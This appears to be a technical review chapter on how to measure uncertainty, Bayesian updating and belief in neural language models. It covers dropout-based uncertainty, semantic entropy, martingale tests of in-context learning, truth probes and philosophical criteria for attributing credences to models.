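In the top row, every version of the network assigns the possible senses about equal probability. In the bottom row, every version assigns one sense a probability close to 1, but the versions differ on which sense. On the Bayesian interpretation, more training data could resolve the disagreement in the bottom row but not the ambiguity in the top one. The Gaussian process method made the same distinction using many probes on one network, whereas Monte Carlo dropout uses many versions of the network.

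Researchers usually call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty. The boundary between them depends on what information the model has. As Liang and colleagues explain, two classes that overlap on one measurement may be separable with a second. Likewise, the sense of "bank" may be impossible to determine from one sentence but obvious from the whole page.

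In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) use the mutual information when training a small language model to imitate a larger one. Their method skips an update when the larger model's predictions vary unusually widely between passes but the smaller model's don't, so that the smaller model doesn't learn from unreliable predictions.

### What sets the size of the spread

A simple calculation brings out several objections to the Bayesian interpretation. Suppose a readout adds up contributions c₁, c₂, … from the units of one layer. Dropout switches off each unit with probability r and scales up the others by 1/(1 − r) to keep the mean the same. The variance of the readout is then

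r/(1 − r) × (c₁² + c₂² + …)

The researcher chooses the dropout rate r, and this choice affects the spread of the readout. If a hundred units contribute 0.02 each, the readout is 2 on average, but for the same weights and sentence its standard deviation is 0.07 when r is 0.1 and 0.24 when r is 0.6. The researcher can treat r as part of the approximation to the posterior and choose the value that gives held-out data the highest probability. This can correct the typical size of the spread, but a single rate for a whole layer can't correct it separately for each input.

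The formula doesn't include the amount of training data. A posterior over weights should narrow as data accumulate, whereas dropout at a fixed rate keeps removing the same share of units. More data can reduce the spread only by changing the weights, for example by distributing the computation over more units. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) trained six kinds of classifier on 250 to 10,000 artificial examples with known class probabilities. With Monte Carlo dropout, average uncertainty on ordinary test points fell or stayed level as the number of examples grew. The paper also reports that Fellaji and colleagues (2024) found that dropout's uncertainty didn't reliably shrink with more data.

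Grefsrud and colleagues found a clearer failure far from the training data. Nearly all the training points lay within about 30 units of the origin, where the dropout network's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. At 80 to 120 units, and at 700 to 1,000, its uncertainty was close to zero. Two methods that are more fully Bayesian, a Gaussian process and a mixture model, gave higher uncertainty at those distances.

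A likely reason is that the scores of a ReLU network grow roughly in proportion to distance. If three passes give scores of 2, 3 and 4 at one point, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98. Ten times further out, the scores might be 20, 30 and 40. They are now spread ten times as widely, but every probability is practically 1. Gal and Ghahramani avoided this problem in one of their tests, which extended a curve of carbon dioxide levels beyond the training data. The network in that test predicted a number, so it had no final step that squashes large scores. Even there, the spread depended on the network's design. With tanh units it was so small that they drew a band of eight standard deviations, instead of the usual two, to make it visible.

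Gal and Ghahramani's argument applies to networks trained with dropout, but many language models are trained without it. Randomly removing units from such a model only damages it, and q has no particular connection to a posterior.

Other methods learn a distribution over weights directly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that learns a mean and a covariance for the small set of extra weights that people often add when fine-tuning a model. Another converts existing extra weights into a distribution without retraining. Both require far less computation than a posterior over billions of weights, but they cover only uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) builds noise into the feed-forward units of small language models, which still trained stably and performed well.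 Activations in these models vary between runs even in ordinary use.

### Results on transformers

In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 small transformers, the largest with about 355 million parameters, and ran each test item 100 times with dropout on. At the standard rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 models lost accuracy. The worst affected, a RoBERTa model specialised in answering questions, fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is no better than guessing on these yes-or-no items.

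These figures may overstate the harm. Caiado and Hahsler scored each pass separately and averaged the accuracies, whereas Monte Carlo dropout averages the predictions before scoring them, and the averaged prediction can be right even when many of the passes are wrong. One model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.000 over the 100 passes, which could mean that the model was extremely robust or that dropout never took effect. Another model still varied from run to run with dropout supposedly off.

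They also concluded that dropout damages memory much more than reasoning. When they raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.6 throughout the network, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 79.2% to 53.3%, while their average on a commonsense test went from 49.2% to 49.7%. But the commonsense average was 50.8% without any dropout, barely better than guessing, so it had almost no room to fall. A few models did better, including a small DeBERTa model that scored 66.9% at the standard dropout rate.

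In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the uncertainty identifies the cases that a doctor should check. In the table, a score of 0 is no better than picking cases at random, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Top probability from one ordinary pass | Top probability after averaging dropout passes | Mutual information from dropout passes |
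|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's death | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Diagnosing outpatients | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Assigning medical codes | 0.25 | −0.23 | −0.12 |

Dropout helped in predicting deaths, but most of the improvement came from averaging the passes, and their disagreement added almost nothing. In the outpatient task, averaging helped slightly, and disagreement did worse than a single ordinary pass. For medical codes, where each document can have many labels, both dropout scores were worse than random. On five smaller datasets about depression and anxiety, the differences between dropout and a single pass were within the margin of error. Disagreement between dropout passes can be useful, but a researcher has to check this for each task.

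### Doubt about weights and doubt about a concept

These studies measure the spread of outputs. To study a network's internal concepts, one would run the network many times with dropout and record the value of a probe or a feature on each pass. The spread of those values could be misleading. Suppose a river probe gives a score of 2, or a probability of 0.88, for each of two sentences. In the first, a hundred units contribute 0.02 each. In the second, a single unit contributes the whole score. By the formula for the readout's variance, a dropout rate of 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 0.07 for the first sentence and 0.67 for the second. The second score is more sensitive to dropout, but the second sentence isn't necessarily more ambiguous.

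Ambiguity also need not make the passes differ. If the correct probability of the river sense is 0.6, a good network could give 0.6 on every pass. The passes would agree completely, and all the uncertainty would be in the average entropy of their predictions.

The spread would represent the posterior only if each pass settled on one sense, with six in ten settling on the river. This is the neural sampling hypothesis from neuroscience, with dropout as the source of variability. But dropout training discourages such sampling in the network's output, because the loss applies to every pass separately. If 60% of such sentences concern rivers, a network that always outputs 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, while one that outputs 0.99 on six passes in ten and 0.01 on the other four has an average loss of 2.22. Hidden units are less constrained, since the loss doesn't apply to them directly, but nothing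 in the method requires them to sample a concept in the right proportions.

Few studies have measured the spread of a network's internal quantities. Gal and Ghahramani mention uncertainty estimates for a network's features as a possible benefit in their appendix, but Liang and colleagues' survey still describes methods that read uncertainty from hidden states and components as under-explored. The nearest example is Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues' *UAT-LITE* (2026), which measures how much each token's embedding (its vector at the start of the network) varies under dropout in BERT, an older language model. It then reduces the attention scores of tokens whose embeddings vary a lot. This cut the expected calibration error, averaged over three tasks, from 0.107 to 0.096. Temperature scaling, which divides all the output scores by one fitted constant, did better on data like the training data.

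Hossain and colleagues call the spread a proxy for epistemic uncertainty about the token, but they measure it before BERT has combined the token with its neighbours. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the standard deviation of each entry is a third of its absolute value, so the measure is a third of the average absolute value of the embedding's entries. It would be the same for "bank" in a sentence about a loan as in one about a river, if the word were at the same position. The better calibration may come from the smaller attention scores, which spread attention more evenly, rather than from any information about which tokens are ambiguous.

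The small networks trained on hidden Markov models would allow a proper test. A researcher could train several networks with dropout on different numbers of sequences from the same process, fit a probe for the hidden state to each, and record the probe's value over many dropout passes. The correct belief after a given run of symbols does not depend on the amount of training data, but uncertainty about the rules of the process should shrink with more data. If the spread of the probe's values also fell towards zero, even where the correct belief was 50–50, it would reflect uncertainty about the weights. A spread that stayed the same could still be mere fragility. It would count as a sampled belief only if the passes divided between the states in the proportions given by Bayes' rule, and those proportions changed correctly with each new symbol.

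## Repeated sampling and tests of Bayesian updating

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and ask it the same question many times. Many treat the spread of the answers as the network's uncertainty.

### What varies between answers

Apart from rounding, the answers differ only because the software draws each token at random. The same text still leads to the same probabilities.

If the answer is a single token, repeated sampling only estimates a probability that can be read directly from one forward pass. Suppose a prompt asks whether "bank" means a riverside, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Ten draws produce exactly seven yeses only 27% of the time, and five or fewer 15% of the time. The share of yeses has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or 0.14.

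The spread also depends on the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give "yes" a probability of 0.84, so the answers agree more often even though the activations have not changed.

Sampling is more useful for long answers, because many different texts can give the same answer. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all its wordings, which are far too numerous to list. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the sum also covers the possible lines of reasoning:

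P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning)

Suppose in 60% of runs the model starts by considering the rain, then answers "riverside" with probability 0.95. In the other 40% it starts by considering where people usually meet, then answers "riverside" with probability 0.1. The overall probability of "riverside" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. The token probabilities at the end of any one run would not match this figure, because by then the model strongly favours one answer.

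The prompt and the weights determine the 0.61, but the activations at the end of the prompt may not represent it. It may be only a property of all the continuations together.

### Grouping answers by meaning

If ten answers all use different words, a researcher needs a way to decide which of them agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by grouping answers by meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) gives a simple version of the procedure:

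1. Draw k answers to the same question.
2. For each pair, use a small language model to estimate the probability that the first answer implies the second, and the probability that the second implies the first. If both are above 0.5, put the two answers in the same group.
3. Take each group's share of the answers as the probability p of its meaning.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p.

Suppose a model explains the word "bank" in ten different ways, six of which describe a riverside and four a financial institution. The entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats, if every wording counts as a separate answer, and 0.67 nats if the answers are grouped by meaning.

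The original version, which *CoE* (2026) also uses, weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for the answer's length. The simple version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for models whose probabilities are not public.

Estimates of semantic entropy from small samples are too low on average. For a 70–30 split between two meanings, the true value is 0.61 nats, but the average estimate from ten draws is 0.56. Rarer meanings may not appear in the sample at all. Liang and colleagues report that McCabe and colleagues (2026) confirmed this bias for both versions and developed a correction.

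A more basic limitation is that semantic entropy measures only agreement between answers. A model that makes the same mistake every time gets a score of zero. So does a model that always replies that "bank" could have either meaning, even though that reply expresses uncertainty.

Semantic entropy is still a standard baseline. *LProp* (2026), a November paper on uncertainty in AI agents, compares against it using ten samples per question. It also compares against a probe that predicts the semantic entropy score, which avoids the extra computation of sampling. *CoE* extends semantic entropy to groups of models, because models that are each perfectly consistent can still give different answers.

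### From component updates to meanings

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty at the end of the computation, in the meanings of the answers. Liang and colleagues put this last among the four places where a researcher can look for uncertainty.

The order follows the computation. The updates from individual components add up to the hidden state (the residual stream at one layer and position), the output layer turns the hidden state into token probabilities, and grouping the answers by meaning turns these into probabilities of meanings. Each step is a fixed function, so it can't add information, and each loses some. For example, summing the updates loses which component contributed what, and grouping the answers loses their wording. However, the last step involves whole answers, and later tokens depend on activations at many positions, so a single hidden state may not determine the meanings.

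An example from a small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, shows why it can matter where uncertainty is measured. The model's sampled answers to a maths question all give the same wrong result, but its hidden state lies near an "uncertain" direction. Semantic entropy is low here, so it would miss the uncertainty. For an opinion question, the token probabilities are spread over many phrasings, but all the answers take the same side, so token entropy would overstate the uncertainty. The "uncertain" direction needs the same scrutiny as any probe, though, because a hidden state might lie near it only because the question resembles others that the model gets wrong.

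In a larger comparison with 3,000 questions from each of three datasets, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model's most likely answer was wrong. The first classifier used only features of the meanings of that answer and 20 samples. The second added features of the token probabilities, the third added the hidden state, and the fourth added component updates. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

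| Information available to the classifier | TriviaQA (trivia) | PopQA (facts about named entities) | MMLU (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Plus component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The sampled meanings already contained most of the usable information. The hidden state helped most with confident mistakes, like the one in the maths example. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all the additions together raised the AUROC by only 0.007 to 0.020. Each classifier kept the earlier features, so the table shows what the hidden state adds to 20 samples, not how well it would do alone. We should also expect some improvement from row to row because each classifier gets more information.

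A test by Liang and colleagues bears on whether models have doubts that barely affect their output. They split the hidden state into a large part that strongly affects the token scores and a small part that hardly affects them. The small part predicted mistakes well by itself, but using both parts was almost no better than using the large part alone. So in these models, most of the detectable information about mistakes is also in the part that strongly affects the output.

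### Predictions that should not drift

Predicting mistakes is a different task from updating beliefs correctly. Before each observation, the expected value of a Bayesian's next prediction must equal the current prediction. This condition is called the martingale property.

Take a coin whose chance of heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. After h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

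(h + 1) / (n + 2)

After three heads in four flips this is 4/6, or 0.667. Another head would raise it to 5/7, or 0.714, and a tail would lower it to 4/7, or 0.571. The expected prediction is therefore

0.667 × 0.714 + 0.333 × 0.571 = 0.667

A person who expected the next flip to raise the prediction on average should have raised it already.

Now suppose a model also predicts 0.667 but would move to 0.80 after a head and 0.60 after a tail. Its expected prediction after the next flip is 0.733. If this model generates a flip and adds it to its own context, its prediction rises on average, even though the generated flip provides no new information about the coin.

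The usual test applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose probability doesn't depend on their order. If coin flips are exchangeable, the current prediction for the next flip must equal the current prediction for the tenth or the hundredth flip from now. Bruno de Finetti proved that predictions that treat an endless sequence as exchangeable are the same as those of a Bayesian who has a prior over some fixed unknown quantity and considers the observations independent given that quantity.

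The test doesn't apply in this form if the unknown quantity can change. In the two-state process from the section on belief states, the belief in state A after one x is 0.682. The expected belief after the next symbol is 0.646, because the process may switch states before then. Bayes' rule requires this drift towards one half.

Another martingale can be confused with the one used to test Bayesian updating. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines an error for each possible token as 1 minus its probability if the token is drawn, and 0 minus its probability if not. A token with probability 0.7 has an error of 0.3 in 70% of draws and −0.7 in the other 30%, so its error averages zero. The paper proves that the running total of these errors is a martingale. The proof works for any model that samples from its own probabilities, however badly it updates, so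 it doesn't show that language models are Bayesian.

### Language models that generate their own data

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests whether language models satisfy the martingale property when they learn from examples in the prompt. It motivates the test with a drug trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the other 50. The order of the patients is irrelevant, so on average the model's forecast for patient 51 shouldn't change when it generates results for other patients first.

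In the simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues gave several models a prompt containing 50 coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. They had the models generate many continuations of 25 or 100 flips, and compared their statistics with those from a Bayesian reference model. Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the reference model's 95% interval, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, results outside the interval were more common.

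Models violated the property sooner on other data. In the main test with 100 numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated it within 50 generated numbers. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it when the data were short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

The researchers also tested whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the correct rate as the number of observed flips grew. They estimated the coin's chance of heads for each continuation and measured how much these estimates varied. A Bayesian's estimates should vary about half as much when the number of observed flips quadruples. The variation shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while GPT-3 and Mistral 7B were closer to the correct rate.

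Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also caution that a model may lose track of the task during a long continuation. If the chance of this is 1% at each step, it will happen in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. Violations over 100 flips could therefore come from occasional lapses rather than a faulty rule for learning. This explanation is less convincing for the violations in shorter continuations, especially because the tests were designed to be robust to outliers. The models tested are several generations old.

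### Averaging over the order of examples

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability but argue that the violations may matter little. They focus on the order of examples. A Bayesian who considers the examples exchangeable makes the same prediction in any order, whereas a transformer processes them at numbered positions and often predicts differently when the order changes.

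Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 0.6, and a model predicts 0.5 for one order of the examples and 0.7 for another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct prediction measures the cost of each error. It averages 0.031 bits over the two orders (a bit is 0.69 nats). The average of the two predictions is exactly 0.6, so its cost is zero. Chlon and colleagues prove the general rule:

average cost of one order = cost of the averaged prediction + cost of using one order instead of the average

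The last term can't be negative. In this example it accounts for the whole error, and the model is Bayesian "in expectation", meaning on average over orders.

They measured log loss in Qwen2.5 models, mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the models' probabilities to avoid extreme values. After 256 examples in a single order, the smaller model's log loss was 0.020 bits higher than that of the Bayesian predictions for sequences of two symbols, and 0.039 bits higher for sequences of four. For the larger model, the differences were 0.011 and 0.022 bits.

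With that many examples, a Bayesian prediction hardly differs from the observed frequency, so a model that repeated the frequency would do just as well. The two differ more in shorter prompts. After four examples with two possible symbols, the smaller model's averaged predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the frequencies by 0.134 bits. But raw frequencies are a weak baseline, because if all four examples are the same symbol, the other symbol's frequency is zero. Adding one to each count before calculating the frequencies reduced the difference to 0.017 bits, and in some other cases the model's predictions were closer to these adjusted frequencies than to the Bayesian predictions.

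The add-one rule is the formula (h + 1) / (n + 2) from the coin example, so it is also a Bayesian prediction. Chlon and colleagues therefore find the near tie unsurprising. But a network could compute this formula from two counts without representing a distribution over the coin's possible biases.

The regression experiment is more informative. The prompt contains pairs of numbers, x and y, and the model predicts y for a new x. As with the lists of numbers from a bell curve, a Bayesian forecast is wider than one from a point estimate, here a single best-fitting line. The extra width depends on the new x and is large enough to measure when there are only a few pairs. After four pairs, the smaller Qwen model's forecast was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the point-estimate forecast in 95% of cases.

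The model's forecast differed from the Bayesian one by 0.77 bits and from the best-fitting line's by 1.43, so it was closer to the Bayesian forecast but still not close. Uncertainty about the kind of task would also widen a model's forecasts, which would automatically bring them nearer the wider of the two references. A better sign of Bayesian updating is that the forecast's width changed with x partly as it should, with a correlation of 0.57 that rose to 0.74 after 16 pairs.

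Two experiments trace the order effect to the position numbers. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the numbering within each example, the predictions varied about 21 times less between orders but became slightly less accurate. The same change badly hurt performance on a task in which the first example had a special meaning, so sensitivity to order can also be useful. Small transformers trained on coin flips, with no position numbers and a readout that ignored order, made predictions that didn't depend on order at all.

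The reply doesn't refute the original finding, because the two papers test different things. Chlon and colleagues score one prediction at a time on data from outside the model, whereas Falck and colleagues let models continue from their own output, where errors can accumulate. Predictions that are almost Bayesian at each step can still drift, because an average gap of 0.02 bits per prediction adds up to 2 bits over 100 predictions, which is easy to detect with enough continuations.

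### Asking the same question in one conversation

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to multiple-choice questions instead of coin flips. They instructed a model to answer the same question repeatedly in one text, so each answer became part of the context for the next. This differs from ordinary repeated sampling, where every run starts afresh.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities for the options of a commonsense question drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt at the start removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues also reduced it by training models to make their early predictions match their later ones.

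The probabilities that a model settles on can be poor. On one set of commonsense questions, repeated answering without initial answers was 50% accurate, compared with 78% for asking once in the usual way. Providing five initial answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues note that the martingale property requires steady average probabilities but is not established by them, and that even a model with the property may be badly calibrated.

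A model could even pass the test by repeating its first answer. Suppose that answer is "riverside" with probability 0.6 and "money" with probability 0.4, and every later answer is the same as the first. After the first answer, the model's probability for "riverside" is either 1 or 0, but the expected value is still 0.6, so the martingale property holds. A Bayesian who was sure that all the answers would be the same would make these same predictions. The test checks whether predictions are consistent with each other, which doesn't require any information about what "bank" means.

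*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related test to beliefs during reasoning. It regresses the change in a model's belief on its initial belief. Under Bayes' rule, the slope should be zero. If initial beliefs of 0.8 rise to 0.9 on average and beliefs of 0.2 fall to 0.1, the slope is 0.33, and the model tends to become more convinced of whatever it already believed.

Networks trained specifically to learn from examples can also fail these tests. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) tested transformers on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the training method would produce an agent that samples from the exact posterior. But the trained networks consistently violated the martingale property. They also violated the condition that two histories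 with the same summary statistics should lead to the same behaviour.

### Recovering a posterior from continuations

Even perfect predictions of the next observation may not reveal the posterior. Suppose one observer is certain that a coin is fair, while another thinks it is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both give the next flip a 50% chance of heads. After seeing one head, the first observer still gives heads a 50% chance, while the second gives it 100%.

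Long continuations distinguish the two observers. If each generates 100 flips, the first almost always produces a mix of heads and tails, while the second produces all heads half the time and all tails the other half. The share of heads in each continuation acts as a sample from the observer's posterior over the coin's bias.

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) used this method on small transformers trained on tasks with known priors. One prompt contained 5 ones and 27 zeros. The distribution of the share of ones across many long continuations closely matched the correct posterior, which has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. With an empty prompt, the same method recovered the prior.

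The method also worked for transformers trained on a small number of regression problems, as long as the prompt came from one of those problems. For a prompt from a new problem, the recovered distribution matched neither of the two posteriors that Aswadi and colleagues considered. They don't know whether the network's updating or their method caused the mismatch, because the method assumes that the network's continuations are at least approximately exchangeable, and they couldn't verify this. It is also unknown whether the method works on large language models. The violations that Falck and colleagues found are a reason to doubt it, since drifting continuations would distort the recovered posterior.

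Repeated sampling can therefore reveal a distribution over a hidden quantity, but only if each sample is long enough to determine that quantity. One-token answers from the same prompt are too short. Aswadi and colleagues leave open how such samples relate to the belief-state geometry that probes find inside networks.

### What a violation rules out

If a model's predictions violate the martingale property on exchangeable data, they aren't exactly those of a Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable. A network whose activations encode a posterior could still violate the property in several ways.

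The network could be using a different model of the data. Order usually matters in text, so a network trained on text might reasonably give recent coin flips more weight, as if the coin could change. Its predictions would then drift and depend on the order of the flips, like the correct beliefs in the two-state process. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the predictions with those of Bayesian models that allow for change, as well as with those of the exchangeable model.

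The posterior could also be approximate. The small transformers trained on Mess3 first added up separate contributions from each symbol and then corrected the result, yet their activations still contained a recognisable belief geometry. Small errors from such an approximation could produce a detectable drift over 100 steps. Alternatively, the activation could hold an accurate posterior that later layers convert into slightly wrong token probabilities.

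Chlon and colleagues found some evidence inside a network that violates exchangeability. Linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B recovered the number of ones in a sequence and its length almost perfectly (R² = 0.9998). They then copied a small part of the activation from one prompt into another with different counts. This moved the difference between the scores for 0 and 1 about 88% of the way to its value in the first prompt. Copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

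Given a prior, the two counts determine the posterior over the coin's bias. The network therefore contains the information needed to compute a posterior, and its predictions depend on at least some of that information. But the counts are also enough to calculate an observed frequency, so their presence doesn't show that the network represents a distribution.

Passing the test wouldn't show that a network's activations encode a posterior either, because the test uses only a sequence of outputs. A program that stores two counts and calculates (h + 1) / (n + 2) satisfies the martingale property exactly, as does the model that repeats its first answer.

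A researcher could apply the same idea directly to a probe. Suppose a probe reads a probability of 0.6 for the river sense of "bank", and the next clause might mention mud. The model mentions mud in 35% of its continuations. The probe reads 0.86 after those continuations and 0.46 after the others. The average is 0.35 × 0.86 + 0.65 × 0.46 = 0.6, as it should be for a posterior about a fixed sense. If the average were 0.75, the readout could still be a useful measure of riverside content, but it wouldn't be a posterior consistent with the model's own predictions. Before attributing such a mismatch to the network, the researcher would have to check that the probe works equally well at both positions.

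## What each reading lets one say the model believes

Suppose a model answers a visitor's question with "The museum is open on Mondays." A researcher applies a readout for "this statement is false" to the activation at the end of the answer and gets 0.6. This score does not establish that the model thinks the museum is probably closed, or that it lied. Both conclusions attribute a belief to the model, and the model might never use the quantity the readout measures, even if the readout changes correctly with every new piece of evidence.

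Philosophers distinguish plain belief, which is all or nothing, from credence, which comes in degrees. A person with a credence of 0.6 that the museum is closed may not believe that it is closed. A credence also differs from a belief about a probability. Someone who is sure that 60% of the city's museums close on Mondays has a credence near 1 in that claim, rather than 0.6.

### Four criteria for a belief

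*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling a representation inside a language model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the readout is right about most statements in areas where the model should know the answer. It is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to recognise true statements. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to 40–60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A high score on settled facts is also ambiguous, because most settled truths are easy to verify online, so a readout for "easy to verify online" would score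 almost as well.

Coherence means that the readings are consistent with one another. If the readout gives a probability of 0.6 that "the museum is open on Mondays" is false, it should give 0.4 that "the museum is not open on Mondays" is false, and a paraphrase should get the same value as the original. The readings must also be consistent for compound sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfection, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Coherence alone doesn't show that a readout captures what the model believes, because a readout of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

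Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects. A direction that marks falsehood for opening hours but truth for chemistry would fail this criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some evidence against uniformity. The direction that best separates true from false statements about cities differs between affirmative and negated statements. They treat the criterion as partly practical, so a better decoding method could reveal a uniform representation where a single direction doesn't.

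Use means that the model relies on the representation as an agent relies on a belief. If a researcher pushes the activation towards "false" and then asks when to visit, the model should stop recommending Monday. The representation fails this test if nothing changes, or if the model only becomes more likely to answer "false" when asked about the statement directly. The right change in behavior can be hard to specify because it depends on the model's goal. For example, a model that aims to mislead also benefits from accurate beliefs but would act on them differently.

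Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also change correctly over time. A representation could therefore meet all four of their criteria without being a posterior, which has to follow Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives.

### Which models should be coherent

Standards of rationality don't apply to a toaster, so it isn't irrational. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that whether these standards apply to a language model depends on its training.

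Hofweber and colleagues start from the claim that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. After pre-training alone, the standard for a model's internal states is how well they help to predict text. An inaccurate picture of the world would be no defect if it predicted the training text better. That text is also full of contradictions, so the states need not be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can give the states a new function and so turn some of them into beliefs. Training on text that people have selected for its truth might do the same.

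If a model aims at the truth, a standard argument for coherent credences uses the Brier score. This is the sum of the squared differences between credences and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that the museum is open and 0.6 that it isn't. Its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not the museum is open. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 in either case. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are.

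On this view, the small networks trained on hidden Markov models have no beliefs, however accurate their "belief states" are, because they learned only to predict symbols. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the similar argument that next-token prediction rules out knowledge. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helps them reproduce. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that they are asking about a state's function rather than its effects. But the effects matter more for predicting a model's behaviour, since a state that tracks the truth and guides the output has the same effects whatever its function.

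Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their view also has a difficulty with fine-tuned models. Human raters reward answers they believe, and those answers may not be true.

### Whether credences explain anything

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to calculate a model's credence in a statement. The researcher asks the model whether the statement is true, adds up the probabilities of all replies that mean "yes", does the same for "no", and computes

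credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose someone asks whether the museum is closed on Mondays, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.42 and "no" a probability of 0.28. Its credence that the museum is closed on Mondays is then 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject this formula. Suppose the reply "probably" has a probability of 0.20. It expresses an attitude to the statement just as "yes" does, so leaving it out seems arbitrary. Counting it as a full "yes" would raise the credence to 0.62 / 0.90 = 0.69, but "probably" is weaker than "yes", and there is no obvious rule for combining them. Hofweber and colleagues exclude such replies because they regard them as comments on the model's confidence. Such comments ought to match the model's credence, so they shouldn't help to define it. That answer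 is reasonable, but it doesn't address another of Keeling and Street's objections, that two wordings of the same question can give different probabilities.

Keeling and Street also doubt that models have credences to measure. Researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean states that help to cause behaviour, as human credences do. The best argument for such states is that they would explain what models can do. For example, a model can use text commands to find its way around a simulated place and then describe it, which would make sense if it had degrees of confidence about the layout. Keeling and Street reply that statistical patterns in language might also explain this. Probes that use a model's activations to tell whether statements are true support the argument a little, but the information they find need not be a belief. If a model had desires that happened to correlate with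 the truth, a probe could use those too. Even a belief-like state may not come in degrees. They conclude that credences are at best a plausible explanation of models' abilities.

### Predicting choices from a single number

More recent work gives credences more to explain. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number could account for many different responses to the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case they gave a model 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, such as whether a patient had kidney disease, and 13 asked for a decision. Their formula for a decision is

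log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z

where z, between 0 and 1, is the model's degree of belief about the case. The constants α and β belong to the type of decision, and β is positive. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were less predictable.

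This alone doesn't show that z is a probability, because any number that rises with the severity of a patient's symptoms might predict whether a model recommends a test. A stricter check described the same threshold in different ways. Acting when the probability is above 20% is the right policy if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and also for a bet that wins four points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra acted at close to the correct threshold under all three descriptions, while the thresholds of the small Gemma 3 4B depended on the wording. For the best models, the formula also made accurate predictions for descriptions and areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it. A number on an arbitrary scale would be unlikely to transfer so well.

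The result is good evidence that credences usefully describe capable models' choices. It doesn't fully answer Keeling and Street, because Smolin and Wilder studied only behaviour and left open what internal state, if any, produces it.

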